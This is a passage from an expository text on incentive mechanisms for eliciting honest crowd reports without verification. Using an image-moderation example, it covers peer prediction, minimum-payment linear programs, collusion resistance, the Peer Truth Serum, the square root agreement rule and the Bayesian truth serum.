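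If workers' beliefs differ by more than this, the requester can also ask for those beliefs and use them in the forecast. Miller and colleagues advise asking before the worker sees the item, because seeing it may affect what the worker remembers believing.

Information that the requester never asks for causes more trouble. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a grant panel who has a hunch about what the panel's computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the panel asks only for her own opinion, the forecast of a peer's answer that it derives from hers leaves out the hunch, and she may misreport her opinion to move the forecast closer to what she expects. They suggest asking her to rate the proposal separately from the point of view of each discipline.

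The remaining assumptions are easier to meet or work around. Different signals must imply different forecasts, but Miller and colleagues show that two signals imply the same forecast only by coincidence. Workers must draw the same conclusions from the same signal. If some are harsher than others, the requester needs a model of each type of worker. If workers dislike risk, the requester can pay them in lottery tickets, so that a higher score means a better chance of winning a fixed prize.

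Peer prediction can also keep workers' standard from shifting in one case where output agreement does not. Suppose there are only two kinds of item and stronger impressions are always stronger evidence of one of them. The requester divides the confidence range from 0 to 1 into equal parts and offers one answer for each part. Miller and colleagues prove that, with suitable payments based on the quadratic rule, workers will choose the part that contains their own confidence if they expect their peers to do the same. They leave open whether this works with more kinds of item.

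Many websites publish ratings as they come in. The requester can then score each rater against the next one, updating the prior after every report. But the last rater has no successor and so no reason to be careful, so the second-to-last can't count on an honest peer, and so on back to the first. The requester can fix this by keeping the last few reports secret until all are in and scoring those raters against one another in a ring.

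### The cheapest payments that reward honesty

Any strictly proper rule makes honesty an equilibrium, but some cost much more than necessary. Jurca and Faltings (2006), in *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback*, proposed computing the cheapest payments. They treat each payment as an unknown and minimise the average payment to an honest worker, while requiring that honesty pay more on average than lying by a chosen margin after every signal, and that no payment be negative. This is a *linear program*, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. If the requester has a fixed budget instead, the same method finds the largest margin the budget allows.

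Suppose the moderation requester wants honesty to be worth at least 1 cent more than lying. The cheapest solution pays nothing when the two reports differ. Let *x* be the payment in cents when both say "problem" and *y* the payment when both say "fine". The conditions after seeing "problem" and after seeing "fine" are

0.40*x* − 0.60*y* ≥ 1

0.85*y* − 0.15*x* ≥ 1

Both hold exactly when *x* = 5.8 and *y* = 2.2. Two honest workers both say "problem" on 8% of items and both say "fine" on 68%, so the average payment is 0.08 × 5.8 + 0.68 × 2.2 = 1.96 cents. Like the ESP game, the rule pays for agreement, but it pays more for agreeing on the rarer answer.

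To get the same 1-cent margin from the quadratic rule, the requester has to multiply the scores by 16 cents. Even if the requester then subtracts a constant so that the lowest payment is zero, honest workers earn 9.2 cents on average, more than four times as much. Jurca and Faltings generated 2,000 random settings for each number of possible answers, and in these settings payments based on scoring rules typically cost two to three times the minimum.

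Most of the extra cost does nothing for incentives. Workers can't affect the peer's report, so an amount that depends only on that report raises their pay without giving them any reason to be honest. In the table of quadratic payments, a worker gets at least 0.28 when the peer says "problem" and at least 0.84 when the peer says "fine". If the requester subtracts these amounts and multiplies the rest by 16 cents, the worker gets 5.8 cents for agreeing on "problem" and 2.2 cents for agreeing on "fine", the same payments the linear program gives.

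### Why one peer is not enough

Honesty is an equilibrium under all these payments, but it isn't the best-paid one. Under the quadratic rule, workers who all say "fine" about everything earn 0.98 each, compared with 0.85 if they are all honest. Always saying "fine" is also an equilibrium, because a worker who says "problem" while everyone else says "fine" gets 0.84.

The cheapest payments increase workers' temptation to agree on an answer without doing the work. If everyone says "fine", each worker earns 2.2 cents, compared with an average of 1.96 cents for honest answers. If everyone says "problem", each earns 5.8 cents, almost three times the honest average, and a worker who answers differently earns nothing.

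Changing the payments can't solve this while the requester compares each worker with only one peer. Let *A* be the payment when both say "problem" and *B* the payment when both say "fine". For honesty to be an equilibrium, a worker must earn less than *A* by saying "fine" when the peer says "problem", and less than *B* by saying "problem" when the peer says "fine". Honest workers sometimes disagree, so their average payment is below 0.2*A* + 0.8*B*. The larger of *A* and *B* is therefore above that average, and all workers can earn it by always giving the answer it rewards.

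Workers can also gain by lying only some of the time. Suppose every worker under the quadratic rule reports all "fine" signals honestly but only 69% of "problem" signals. A worker who has seen a problem then expects a peer to say "problem" with probability 0.275, at which both answers pay the same. This is an equilibrium, and it pays 0.88, more than honesty does.

Miller and colleagues proposed charging each worker an amount equal to someone else's score. The net payments then add up to zero, so the group as a whole can't profit from colluding. But the group earns just as much by ignoring the images as by looking at them.

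### Comparing each report with several peers

*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) solves this problem by comparing each report with at least three others and paying for near-agreement rather than complete agreement. Honest workers make mistakes, so a perfectly unanimous group is a little suspicious.

The table shows how many of three honest peers a moderation worker expects to say "problem".

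| The worker saw | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "problem" | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| "fine" | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Suppose the requester pays a worker only if exactly two of the three peers gave the same answer as the worker. To make honesty worth 1 cent more than lying, the payment has to be 10.6 cents for "problem" and 6.9 cents for "fine". Honest workers then earn 1.95 cents on average, almost the same as with a single peer. If all the workers give the same answer, they earn nothing. Jurca and Faltings add a small payment for disagreeing with peers who all gave the same answer, so a worker in a unanimous group gains by giving the other answer. Honesty is then the only equilibrium in which all workers behave alike and nobody randomises.

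The method needs at least four workers: the one being paid and three peers. For honest answers to be an equilibrium, "fine" must pay more than "problem" at some number of "problem" reports among the peers, and less at some higher number. To rule out equilibria in which every worker gives the same answer, neither number can be zero or the total number of peers. Three is the smallest number of peers that leaves two numbers in between.

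A cheaper version keeps the unanimous equilibria but makes them pay slightly less than honesty. In the moderation example, one such set of payments costs the requester about 1.6 cents per honest report. The table compares the four schemes, all of which make honesty worth 1 cent more than lying when peers are honest.

| Average pay in cents | All honest | All say "fine" | All say "problem" |
|---|---|---|---|
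| Quadratic rule, one peer | 9.2 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| Cheapest payments, one peer | 1.96 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Three peers, nothing for unanimity | 1.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Three peers, a little for unanimity | 1.59 | just under 1.59 | just under 1.59 |

These payments are designed for colluding workers who all follow the same plan. If workers can take different roles, three of them can always say "problem" while the fourth always says "fine". Each of the three then has two peers who agree and earns 10.6 cents, the fourth gets only the token payment, and none of the four gains by switching. Jurca and Faltings argue that the fourth worker would refuse to join because that worker would earn more by answering honestly. This argument is less convincing if the same four people label many images, because they could take turns in the low-paid role and earn an average of about 8 cents each.

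A better fix is to give the token payment for joining a unanimous group instead of opposing one. The fourth worker then prefers to switch to "problem", so the arrangement is no longer an equilibrium. Jurca and Faltings show that with four workers who don't randomise, only three equilibria remain: everyone is honest, everyone says "fine", or everyone says "problem". The last two pay only the token amount. If at least one of the four is certain to be honest, only the honest equilibrium remains.

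No payment rule can prevent some kinds of collusion. If workers can discuss their answers after seeing the image, each knows what the others will report, so the payment for each answer is the same whatever the worker saw. Those payments can't make "problem" the better answer for a worker who saw a problem and also make "fine" the better answer for one who didn't.

Protecting against collusion can also be expensive. Jurca and Faltings generated 5,000 random problems and calculated the cost of making honesty the best choice for each colluder, whatever the other colluders reported. It cost almost nothing extra when less than a third of the workers colluded, but beyond that the cost rose steeply. They prove that it becomes impossible when more than half collude. Someone who controls several accounts is even harder to deter, because one account can lose money to enrich the others. In an example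 with six reviews of a plumber, the largest payment needed to make honesty worth at least a dollar more than lying was about $46 when one person wrote three of the reviews, and more than $5,500 when they wrote five.

Jurca and Faltings leave out workers who randomise, because they think people are unlikely to coordinate on anything so complicated. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, work out every equilibrium of peer prediction for questions with two possible answers, including those in which workers randomise. They show that a carefully chosen scoring rule makes honesty pay more than any other equilibrium in which reports depend on signals, and that a further change to the payments makes it pay more than the uninformative equilibria too. They suggest that the large number of equilibria may partly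 explain why workers paid by peer prediction in a Mechanical Turk test were honest less often than those paid a flat fee.

### When everyone swaps the labels

Kong and colleagues' result requires one answer to be more common than the other, because workers could also agree to swap the labels, saying "fine" when they see a problem and "problem" when they don't. A requester who knows that workers see problems on 20% of items would notice if 80% of the reports were "problem". But if both answers were equally common, swapped reports would look just like honest ones.

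A requester who doesn't know the prior has this difficulty with every website. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that no payment rule that works without the prior can make honesty pay strictly more than swapped labels in every setting.

The proof compares two websites. On the first, workers see problems on 20% of items, as in the moderation example. The second is identical except that the two signals are switched, so workers see problems on 80% of items. If workers on the first website all report the opposite of what they see, their reports look exactly like honest reports from the second. The requester can't tell the two situations apart and has to pay the same in both. Similarly, reversed reports from the second website earn the same as honest reports from the first.

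Honesty can't always pay strictly more than swapping. If it did, honest workers on the first website would earn more than swappers there, who earn the same as honest workers on the second. By the same reasoning, honest workers on the second website would earn more than honest workers on the first, which is a contradiction. The argument extends to questions with more answers, such as star ratings, where workers could agree on any reshuffling of the labels.

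In practice, swapping is much less of a threat than everyone saying "fine". Kong and Schoenebeck call it unnatural and risky, because it takes a lot of coordination and gains workers nothing if the rule pays swapped and honest reports equally. Workers who swap also still have to look at the items, so their reports contain the information the requester wants, and a few images with known answers would show whether the labels were swapped. Kong and Schoenebeck therefore aim for a rule under which honesty pays as much as any relabelling and strictly more than any other equilibrium in which all workers behave alike. Their rule works without knowledge of the prior, but workers have to forecast their peers' answers as well as give their own.

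## Paying more for matching on rare answers

Peer prediction removes output agreement's penalty for unusual answers, but the requester has to know what workers believe after each signal. A simpler rule requires knowing only how often each answer occurs. The requester still pays for a match, but divides the reward by the answer's frequency. In the moderation example, 20% of honest reports are "problem" and 80% are "fine", so two workers who both say "problem" earn 1/0.2 = 5 each, two who both say "fine" earn 1/0.8 = 1.25 each, and two who disagree earn nothing. Wang (2024) calls this the 1/prior mechanism in the lecture slides *Information Elicitation*.

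### Why dividing by frequency works

With honest peers, a worker's average pay is as follows.

| The worker saw | Says "problem" | Says "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| "problem" | 0.40 × 5 = 2.00 | 0.60 × 1.25 = 0.75 |
| "fine" | 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 | 0.85 × 1.25 = 1.06 |

Honesty pays best in both rows. The proof for any number of answers takes one step. Let *P*(*t*) be the frequency of answer *t*, and *P*(*t* | *s*) the probability that a peer saw *t*, according to a worker who saw *s*. If peers are honest, that worker earns on average

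*P*(*t* | *s*) / *P*(*t*)

by reporting *t*. This is the factor by which seeing *s* changes the probability that a peer saw *t*. When signals are self-predicting, the factor is larger for *s* than for any other answer, so the worker does best by reporting *s*. When they aren't, some worker does at least as well by reporting something else. Honesty is therefore a strict equilibrium exactly when signals are self-predicting.

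With two possible answers, a worker paid by the 1/prior rule expects to earn more by saying "problem" whenever they think a peer is more likely than usual to say it, which here means a probability above 0.2. The threshold was 0.5 under output agreement and 0.275 under the quadratic version of peer prediction. Suppose a worker sees a problem but raises their probability that a peer saw one only from 0.20 to 0.25. That worker would expect to earn more by saying "fine" under peer prediction, but more by saying "problem" under the 1/prior rule. Under this rule, the requester doesn't need to know how far workers' beliefs move, as long as they move in the right direction.

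A worker who doesn't look at the item earns 1 on average for either answer, because 0.2 × 5 and 0.8 × 1.25 are both 1. Faltings and colleagues call this property *arbitrage-free* and prove that a rule needs it to be truthful no matter how little a worker's belief changes. If one answer paid better for people who know only the frequencies, it would also pay better for someone whose signal had barely changed their mind. Faltings and colleagues also prove that such a rule can reward only matches, in inverse proportion to frequency, apart from an amount that depends only on the peer's report. The requester can use that amount to subtract 1 from every payment, so that guessing earns nothing on average. But a worker who always says "problem" wins the top payment on 20% of items, while an honest one wins it on only 8%. Zhang and colleagues note that this can tempt workers who care about more than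 their average pay.

### When the requester has the wrong frequencies

Faltings and colleagues call their version of the rule the *Peer Truth Serum*. It is meant for people who arrive over time and report on the same thing, such as the quality of a product. The requester publishes the share of each answer so far and divides the payment for a match by the share of the matching answer. At first, the published shares may be far from what people believe.

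With two answers, workers now say "problem" if they think the probability that a peer will say it is above its published share. In the moderation example, that probability is 40% for workers who see a problem and 15% for those who don't, so honesty remains an equilibrium as long as the published share of "problem" is between 15% and 40%. The general theorem covers any number of answers, but its guarantee applies to a narrower range. In this example, it guarantees honesty only if each published frequency is within about 17% of its true value, which for "problem" means between 16.6% and 23.4%.

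Outside the safe range, workers lie, but their lies move the published shares closer to the true ones. Suppose the requester knows nothing and starts the tally with 50 invented reports of each answer. Workers who saw a problem think an honest peer has a 40% chance of reporting one, which is below the published 50%, so they say "fine", as do those who saw none. After 25 such reports, the share of "problem" has fallen to 40%. Below 40%, honesty is an equilibrium again, and honest reports then bring the share down to 20%. Faltings and colleagues call such lies *helpful*, because they only add to answers that the published figures underrate.

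This correction works only if, whenever workers think a published share is too high, it is too high. Faltings and colleagues prove that every rule of this kind needs some such condition. With three or more possible answers, workers must also share a prior. Finally, workers have to become honest once honesty is an equilibrium. Everyone clicking "fine" is still an equilibrium too, and the payments don't force workers out of it.

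No rule that collects only answers can be truthful for workers with every possible prior. Suppose two moderation workers agree about how accurate workers are. One thinks that 20% of items break the rules and has just seen a problem. The other thinks that 77% do and has just seen nothing wrong. Both put the chance that a peer saw a problem at 40%. If pay depends only on a worker's report and a peer's, then for each answer they could give, both workers expect the same pay, so at most one of them has a strict reason to be honest.

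The same payments also follow from a different idea, paying workers for improving the published figures. Suppose the requester treats the published shares as a forecast of a peer's report and scores them with the logarithmic rule. One more report of answer *r* raises its share *R*(*r*) slightly, and the logarithm of *R*(*r*) rises at the rate 1/*R*(*r*). If the peer also says *r*, the worker has therefore improved the forecast in proportion to 1/*R*(*r*), which is what the Peer Truth Serum pays.

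### Taking the frequencies from the workers' own reports

Using a fixed frequency gives workers a reason to collude. If everyone says "problem" about everything, every pair matches and each worker earns 5 per item, four times the 1.25 that honest workers earn. If everyone says "fine" about everything, each worker earns 1.25, the same as honest workers, but only because of the numbers in this example.

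*Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* (Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, 2016) removes the temptation by measuring the frequencies in the reports themselves. The requester collects reports on a large batch of similar items and counts how often each answer appears, leaving out the report of the worker being paid. If everyone says "problem", its frequency is 1 and a match pays only 1, while honest workers still earn 1.25. The paper subtracts 1 from every payment, so unanimous workers earn 0 and honest ones 0.25, then multiplies the result by a number large enough to cover the effort of looking.

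Partial collusion doesn't help either. Radanovic and colleagues illustrate this with ten tasks, four possible answers and 40 reports, of which 50% are *a*, 30% are *b*, and 10% each are *c* and *d*. Suppose a worker whose own answer is *a* expects honest peers to say *a* with probability 0.75, *b* and *c* with probability 0.1 each, and *d* with probability 0.05. After the subtraction, reporting *a* earns 0.75/0.5 − 1 = 0.5 on average, while *b* earns −0.67, *c* earns 0 and *d* earns −0.5. If the workers agree to report *d* as *a* and *c* as *b*, the chance of matching on *a* rises to 0.8, but the frequency of *a* rises to 0.6, so the average payment falls to 0.33.

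Whenever workers merge several signals into one answer, the payment for that answer is a weighted average of the payments each signal would have earned under honest reporting. When signals are self-predicting, a worker's own signal has the highest of those payments, so mixing in others can only lower the average. Workers who only swap labels keep the full amount, and Kong and Schoenebeck's proof about relabelling implies that this is true of any rule that works without the prior.

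Everyone giving the same answer is still an equilibrium, because a worker who departs from it matches nobody, but it pays less than everyone answering honestly. A minority of honest workers can also give careless workers a reason to answer honestly, if the requester raises the payments. If half of the peers guess, saying "problem" one time in five regardless of the item, an honest worker's advantage over guessing drops from 0.25 to 0.125, and the requester has to double all payments to restore it. If only one peer in ten is honest, payments have to be ten times as large as when all peers are honest.

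Each worker can answer just one item, and workers don't have to share a prior. The rule needs enough items to measure how often each answer is given. For small batches, Radanovic and colleagues count only one report from each item, including the peer's, and pay 0 if the worker's answer doesn't appear in that sample. Guessers still earn exactly 0 on average. With ten moderation items, honest workers earn an average of 0.22 before scaling, close to the 0.25 they would earn with a very large batch.

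With two possible answers, honesty is the best-paid equilibrium in a batch of any size. With more answers, the batch has to be larger if workers easily confuse them. Suppose that seeing "three stars" doubles the chance that a peer saw three stars and raises the chance that the peer saw four stars by half. The ratio of the second increase to the first is then 0.5. If the rarest answer makes up 5% of reports, honesty remains the best-paid equilibrium at ratios up to 0.19 in a batch of ten items, 0.55 in a batch of 30 and 0.96 in a batch of 100.

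The items also have to look alike before a worker studies them. If workers can tell items apart by a superficial feature, they can agree to say "problem" about a few recognisable ones and answer the rest honestly. The overall frequency of "problem" then hardly changes, so each worker earns nearly 5 on those items.

### The square root agreement rule

The 1/prior rule and the rules derived from it all depend on self-predicting signals. That condition is mild when there are two answers, but a vague third answer can violate it. Suppose 20% of items are violations and workers can say "problem", "suspicious" or "fine". Workers see "problem" in 60% of violations and "suspicious" in 40%. They see "suspicious" in 30% of allowed items and "fine" in 70%. Overall, 12% of signals are "problem", 32% are "suspicious" and 56% are "fine". A worker who sees "suspicious" expects a peer to see "problem" with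 probability 0.15 and "suspicious" with probability 0.325. The 1/prior rule therefore pays this worker an average of 0.325/0.32 = 1.02 for answering truthfully and 0.15/0.12 = 1.25 for saying "problem".

Kamble, Shah and colleagues (2023) solve this problem in *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* by dividing by a different number, the answer's *popularity index*. For every item that the worker did not answer, the requester picks two of the workers who did. An answer's index is the square root of the share of these items on which both workers gave that answer. A match on the answer pays a constant divided by its index, or nothing if no pair agreed on it.

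In the two-answer moderation example, two honest workers both say "problem" on 8% of items and both say "fine" on 68%. With the constant set to 1, a match on "problem" pays 1/√0.08 = 3.54 and a match on "fine" pays 1/√0.68 = 1.21.

| The worker saw | Says "problem" | Says "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| "problem" | 1.41 | 0.73 |
| "fine" | 0.53 | 1.03 |

Whichever signal the worker saw, the truth pays 1.94 times as much as the lie. To see why truth wins in general, write *P*(*s*, *t*) for the probability that one worker sees *s* and the other sees *t*. A worker who sees *s* earns √*P*(*s*, *s*) / *P*(*s*) on average for the truth, and *P*(*s*, *t*) / (*P*(*s*) √*P*(*t*, *t*)) for reporting *t*. The truth therefore pays more if

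√(*P*(*s*, *s*) × *P*(*t*, *t*)) > *P*(*s*, *t*)

In the example, the left side is √(0.08 × 0.68) = 0.233 and the right side is 0.12. When workers are symmetric and make their mistakes independently, the left side is always at least as large as the right, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal only if the two signals carry the same information about the item, and then the requester can combine them into one answer without losing information. Self-prediction is no longer necessary. In the three-answer example, a worker who sees "suspicious" now earns 1.01 for the truth, 0.84 for "fine" and 0.56 for "problem".

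Honesty also pays better than any other plan that all workers follow alike, apart from swapping labels. An honest worker's average pay, before seeing the item, is the sum of the popularity indexes, which is √0.08 + √0.68 = 1.11 in the two-answer example. If reports have nothing to do with the items, average pay is exactly 1, whether workers always give the same answer or guess at random. Plans between these and honesty pay an amount in between. Under the quadratic rule, workers could earn more than honest ones by reporting only 69% of the problems they saw, but under this rule that plan pays 1.07.

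The drop has a geometric explanation. Each answer can be drawn as an arrow whose length is its popularity index and whose direction depends on the kinds of item that produce the answer. Average pay is the total length of the arrows. If workers merge two answers, the two arrows are joined end to end and replaced by a single arrow from start to finish. This arrow is shorter than the two combined unless both point the same way.

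The table compares the four rules that pay for a match, with no constant subtracted.

| Average pay per item | All honest | All say "fine" | All say "problem" | One says "fine" without looking, the rest are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1/prior, fixed frequencies | 1.25 | 1.25 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Frequencies from the reports | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
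| Square root agreement | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Kamble and colleagues prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium once there are enough items, but they don't say how many are enough. The batch as a whole must have that many, but each worker can still answer just one. In the moderation example, the number can be quite small. With ten other items, there is a 43% chance that no pair of honest workers agrees on "problem", and then a match on it pays nothing. A worker who saw a problem therefore earns 0.64 on average by saying so and 0.74 by saying "fine". With 20 other items, the worker earns 1.14 by telling the truth and 0.73 by lying. A website with thousands of items has enough unless some answer is extremely rare.

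Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, objects that the rule's guarantee is weak, because honesty beats only those equilibria in which all workers behave the same way. Kamble and colleagues give an example themselves. Suppose the workers assigned to one item all say "problem", and everyone is honest about everything else. The popularity indexes come from the other items, so they don't change, and each of these workers earns 3.54 on that item instead of an average of 1.11. None of them would gain by answering differently.

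Strangers who receive items at random can hardly organise this unless the item itself suggests the plan. The objection is stronger for ratings of a restaurant or a plumber, where raters choose what they rate and may know one another. It applies equally to the crowdsourcing version of the Peer Truth Serum, which would pay 5 for the same trick. Kamble and colleagues sketch a variant for pairs of workers who answer the same long list of items. They prove that no combination of plans pays more than honesty if each worker treats all the items alike, but only in the limit of an infinitely long list.

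The square root rule also allows less variation between workers. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument assumes that workers are interchangeable, whereas the crowdsourcing version of the Peer Truth Serum lets each worker hold different beliefs, as long as those beliefs are self-predicting. Kamble and colleagues therefore recommend their rule for factual questions about an experience, such as whether a handyman arrived on time, and not for star ratings, where a harsh rater and a lenient one may rate the same visit differently.

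## Asking workers to predict what others will say

To pay more for rare answers, a requester must know how common each answer is or have a batch of similar items from which to estimate it. Someone running a one-off survey may have neither. Peer prediction requires even more, because the requester must also know workers' beliefs. Miller and colleagues suggested estimating these from past ratings, but Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, object that this is circular. If past raters were honest without incentives, the requester doesn't need peer prediction, and if they weren't, their ratings give the wrong beliefs. The requester can instead ask workers what they expect others to answer.

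### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist at MIT, proposed asking every worker two questions about the same item. For an image, they would be:

- Does this image break the rules?
- What share of the other workers will say that it does?

Prelec's rule, the *Bayesian truth serum*, pays an *information score* for the answer and a *prediction score* for the forecast. Let *f*ₖ be the share of workers who gave answer *k*. Let *m*ₖ be the geometric mean of the shares that workers forecast for that answer, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* forecasts. A worker who gives answer *k* gets an information score of

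ln(*f*ₖ / *m*ₖ)

The score is positive if the answer turns out to be more common than the crowd predicted, and negative if it is less common. If the worker forecast a share *q*ₖ for each answer *k*, the prediction score is

Σₖ *f*ₖ ln(*q*ₖ / *f*ₖ)

A perfect forecast scores 0 and any other forecast scores less. This is a version of the logarithmic scoring rule, so workers do best by forecasting what they really expect.

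Paying workers when their answer is more common than the crowd predicted rewards honesty, because each worker should expect the crowd to underestimate how common that worker's own answer is. A worker who saw "problem" expects 40% of the crowd to say "problem", but expects the average forecast to be below 40%, because workers who saw "fine" will forecast only 15%. Similarly, a worker who saw "fine" expects 85% to say "fine", but expects the average forecast to be lower because workers who saw "problem" will forecast only 60%.

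The table gives the scores in a large, honest crowd.

| | Item breaks the rules | Item is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say "problem" | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Geometric mean of forecasts for "problem" | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| **Information score for "problem"** | 0.80 | −0.50 |
| Share who say "fine" | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean of forecasts for "fine" | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| **Information score for "fine"** | −0.54 | 0.09 |

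A worker who saw "problem" thinks the item breaks the rules with probability 0.6, so their expected information score is 0.6 × 0.80 − 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.28 for saying "problem" and −0.29 for saying "fine". A worker who saw "fine" thinks the probability of a violation is 0.1, and expects a score of 0.03 for telling the truth and −0.37 for lying.

The proof for any number of answers depends on using the geometric mean. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so the score for "problem" is the average of ln(*f* / *q*) over the other workers, where *q* is each one's forecast for "problem". Suppose the item breaks the rules, so that *f* is 0.60. For a worker who saw "problem" and forecast 0.40, *f* / *q* is 1.5, which is also the factor by which learning that another worker saw "problem" would raise this worker's belief in a violation, from 0.6 to 0.9. For a worker who saw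 "fine" and forecast 0.15, *f* / *q* is 4, and learning that another worker saw "problem" would raise this worker's belief by the same factor, from 0.1 to 0.4.

By Bayes' rule, the two factors are equal whenever workers make mistakes independently. An answer therefore scores well if learning it would lead another worker to assign a higher probability to the truth about the item. In effect, the information score applies the logarithmic scoring rule to a truth that the requester never sees. Because that rule is proper, workers do best by reporting their real signal.

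### What the truth serum pays, and to whom

Honest workers lose a little on the forecast because nobody can know the exact share in advance. The expected prediction score is −0.14 for workers who answer "problem" and −0.06 for those who answer "fine". In total, workers who see a problem expect to earn 0.14 and those who see none expect to lose 0.03, so the requester has to add a fixed amount to keep them from losing money.

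Across the whole crowd, these gains and losses cancel. The average information score is Σₖ *f*ₖ ln(*f*ₖ / *m*ₖ), and the average prediction score is the same sum with the opposite sign. They cancel whatever the workers report, so a crowd that agrees to say "fine" about everything earns the same as an honest one. Giving the prediction score less weight would change this. At half weight, honest workers would earn an average of 0.04, while a crowd that ignored the images would still earn 0.

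The scores can also help the requester decide which answer is right. Suppose the share of workers who notice a violation fell to 40%, while false alarms stayed at 10%. A majority vote would then miss every violation. But on a violation, "problem" would still be much more common than predicted, and it would score 0.81 while "fine" would score −0.30. In 2006, Prelec and Sebastian Seung described this method for finding the truth when most people are wrong.

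All of this relies on workers sharing a prior. Lehmann observes that a requester can use the second question to check this, though no study has reported doing so. In the moderation example, workers with a shared prior should give only two forecasts, 40% if they say "problem" and 15% if they say "fine". Lehmann adds that public datasets from similar surveys often show very different priors.

The rule also needs a large crowd. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three workers in which someone who had a good experience expects to score −0.45 for reporting it and 0.30 for lying. In a small crowd an answer may get no votes, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so Prelec's rule for finite crowds adds one invented vote for each answer. With few real votes, the invented ones make a rare answer look common. In the moderation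 example, a worker who saw "fine" expects a higher information score for saying "problem" whenever the crowd has 12 members or fewer. The crowd size needed depends on the prior, so a requester who doesn't know the prior can't tell whether the crowd is big enough.

Because the scores use logarithms, a worker who forecasts that nobody will say "problem" risks an unlimited loss, even in a large crowd. That one forecast also makes the geometric mean of all the forecasts 0, so the information score for "problem" becomes infinite.

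### A version for three workers

Witkowski and Parkes replace the logarithms with the quadratic rule, and replace the crowd with two other workers. Each worker still gives an answer and a forecast. To pay Ann, the requester uses Bob's forecast and Carol's answer:

1. Take Bob's forecast of the share who will say "problem", and measure its distance from 0 or from 1, whichever is nearer.
2. If Ann said "problem", raise Bob's forecast by that distance. If she said "fine", lower it by the same distance. The result is Ann's *shadow forecast*.
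3. Score the shadow forecast against Carol's answer with the quadratic rule. This is Ann's information score.
4. Score Ann's own forecast against Carol's answer in the same way, and add the two scores.

If Bob saw "problem", he forecasts 0.40, so Ann's shadow forecast is 0.80 if she says "problem" and 0 if she says "fine". If Bob saw "fine", he forecasts 0.15, and her shadow forecast is 0.30 or 0.

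The method relies on the fact that, under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who has to choose from a short list does best by choosing the number closest to their true belief. This isn't always true under the logarithmic rule. Ann doesn't know what Bob saw, but she can consider both cases. The table shows what she would believe about Carol in each case and which shadow forecast is closer to that belief.

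| | If Bob saw "problem" | If Bob saw "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's forecast | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Ann's belief if she saw "problem" | 0.55 (closer to 0.80 than to 0) | 0.30 (closer to 0.30 than to 0) |
| Ann's belief if she saw "fine" | 0.30 (closer to 0 than to 0.80) | 0.12 (closer to 0 than to 0.30) |

Honesty gives Ann the better shadow forecast in all four cases. Bob's forecast uses only his own signal, whereas Ann's belief uses both his and hers. Her belief is therefore above his forecast if she saw "problem" and below it if she saw "fine". Because Bob's forecast moves the same distance up or down, the honest direction always leaves it closer to her belief. Averaged over what Bob may have seen, Ann's information score if she saw "problem" is 0.75 for the truth and 0.60 for a lie. If she saw "fine", it is 0.85 for the truth and 0.81 for a lie.

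The requester doesn't need to know anything about the prior, although the workers still have to share one. Total scores lie between 0 and 2, so nobody can lose money. The requester can also score workers in groups of three as they arrive and publish each group's answers immediately, whereas under Prelec's rule the requester has to wait for the whole crowd.

Workers can earn the most under this rule if none of them examines the items. Honest workers earn 1.68 on average, but if everyone says "fine" and forecasts that nobody will say "problem", everyone earns the maximum of 2. For groups of at least four, Witkowski and Parkes suggest fixing the total budget, leaving out one worker at random, paying the others by the rule and giving the left-out worker whatever remains. The group then earns the same total in every equilibrium, so honesty pays it no less than the alternatives, but also no more.

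### Asking before and after the worker sees the item

If workers have different priors, a forecast made after seeing the item doesn't reveal what they saw. A forecast of 40% can come from a worker who thinks violations are rare and has just seen one, or from a worker who thinks they are common and has just seen nothing wrong.

*Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (Witkowski and Parkes) asks each worker to forecast the chance that a peer will see a problem with the item, once before the worker sees the item and once after. A forecast that rises implies the answer "problem", and one that falls implies "fine". The requester can therefore distinguish two workers who both end at 40% if one started at 20% and the other at 49%. The requester infers each worker's answer this way instead of asking for it, then uses it to score a peer's two forecasts with a proper scoring rule. A worker's own inferred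 answer affects only the peer's pay, so the worker gains nothing by distorting it. The method needs only two workers, and their priors can be completely different as long as each thinks that seeing a problem makes it more likely that a peer saw one.

A second forecast is more work than a click, so Witkowski and Parkes also designed a rule in which the worker makes a forecast before seeing the item and then just answers. The requester combines the two into a single forecast and scores it against the peer's answer with the quadratic rule:

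(1 − *w*) × earlier forecast + *w* × answer

where the answer counts as 1 for "problem" and 0 for "fine". With a weight *w* of 0.25, a worker who forecast 0.20 ends up with 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.40 after saying "problem" and 0.15 after saying "fine". These are the same forecasts that a requester who knew the prior would have used in peer prediction.

Any weight up to twice the gap between a worker's beliefs after the two signals works. Here the gap is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25, so the limit is 0.5. With a weight of 0.8, a worker could forecast 100% in advance and then always say "fine", which gives a combined forecast of 0.20 every time. That is safer than the honest combined forecasts of 0.84 and 0.04, which are too extreme. The requester therefore needs to know the smallest such gap for any worker, although a cautious guess is enough.

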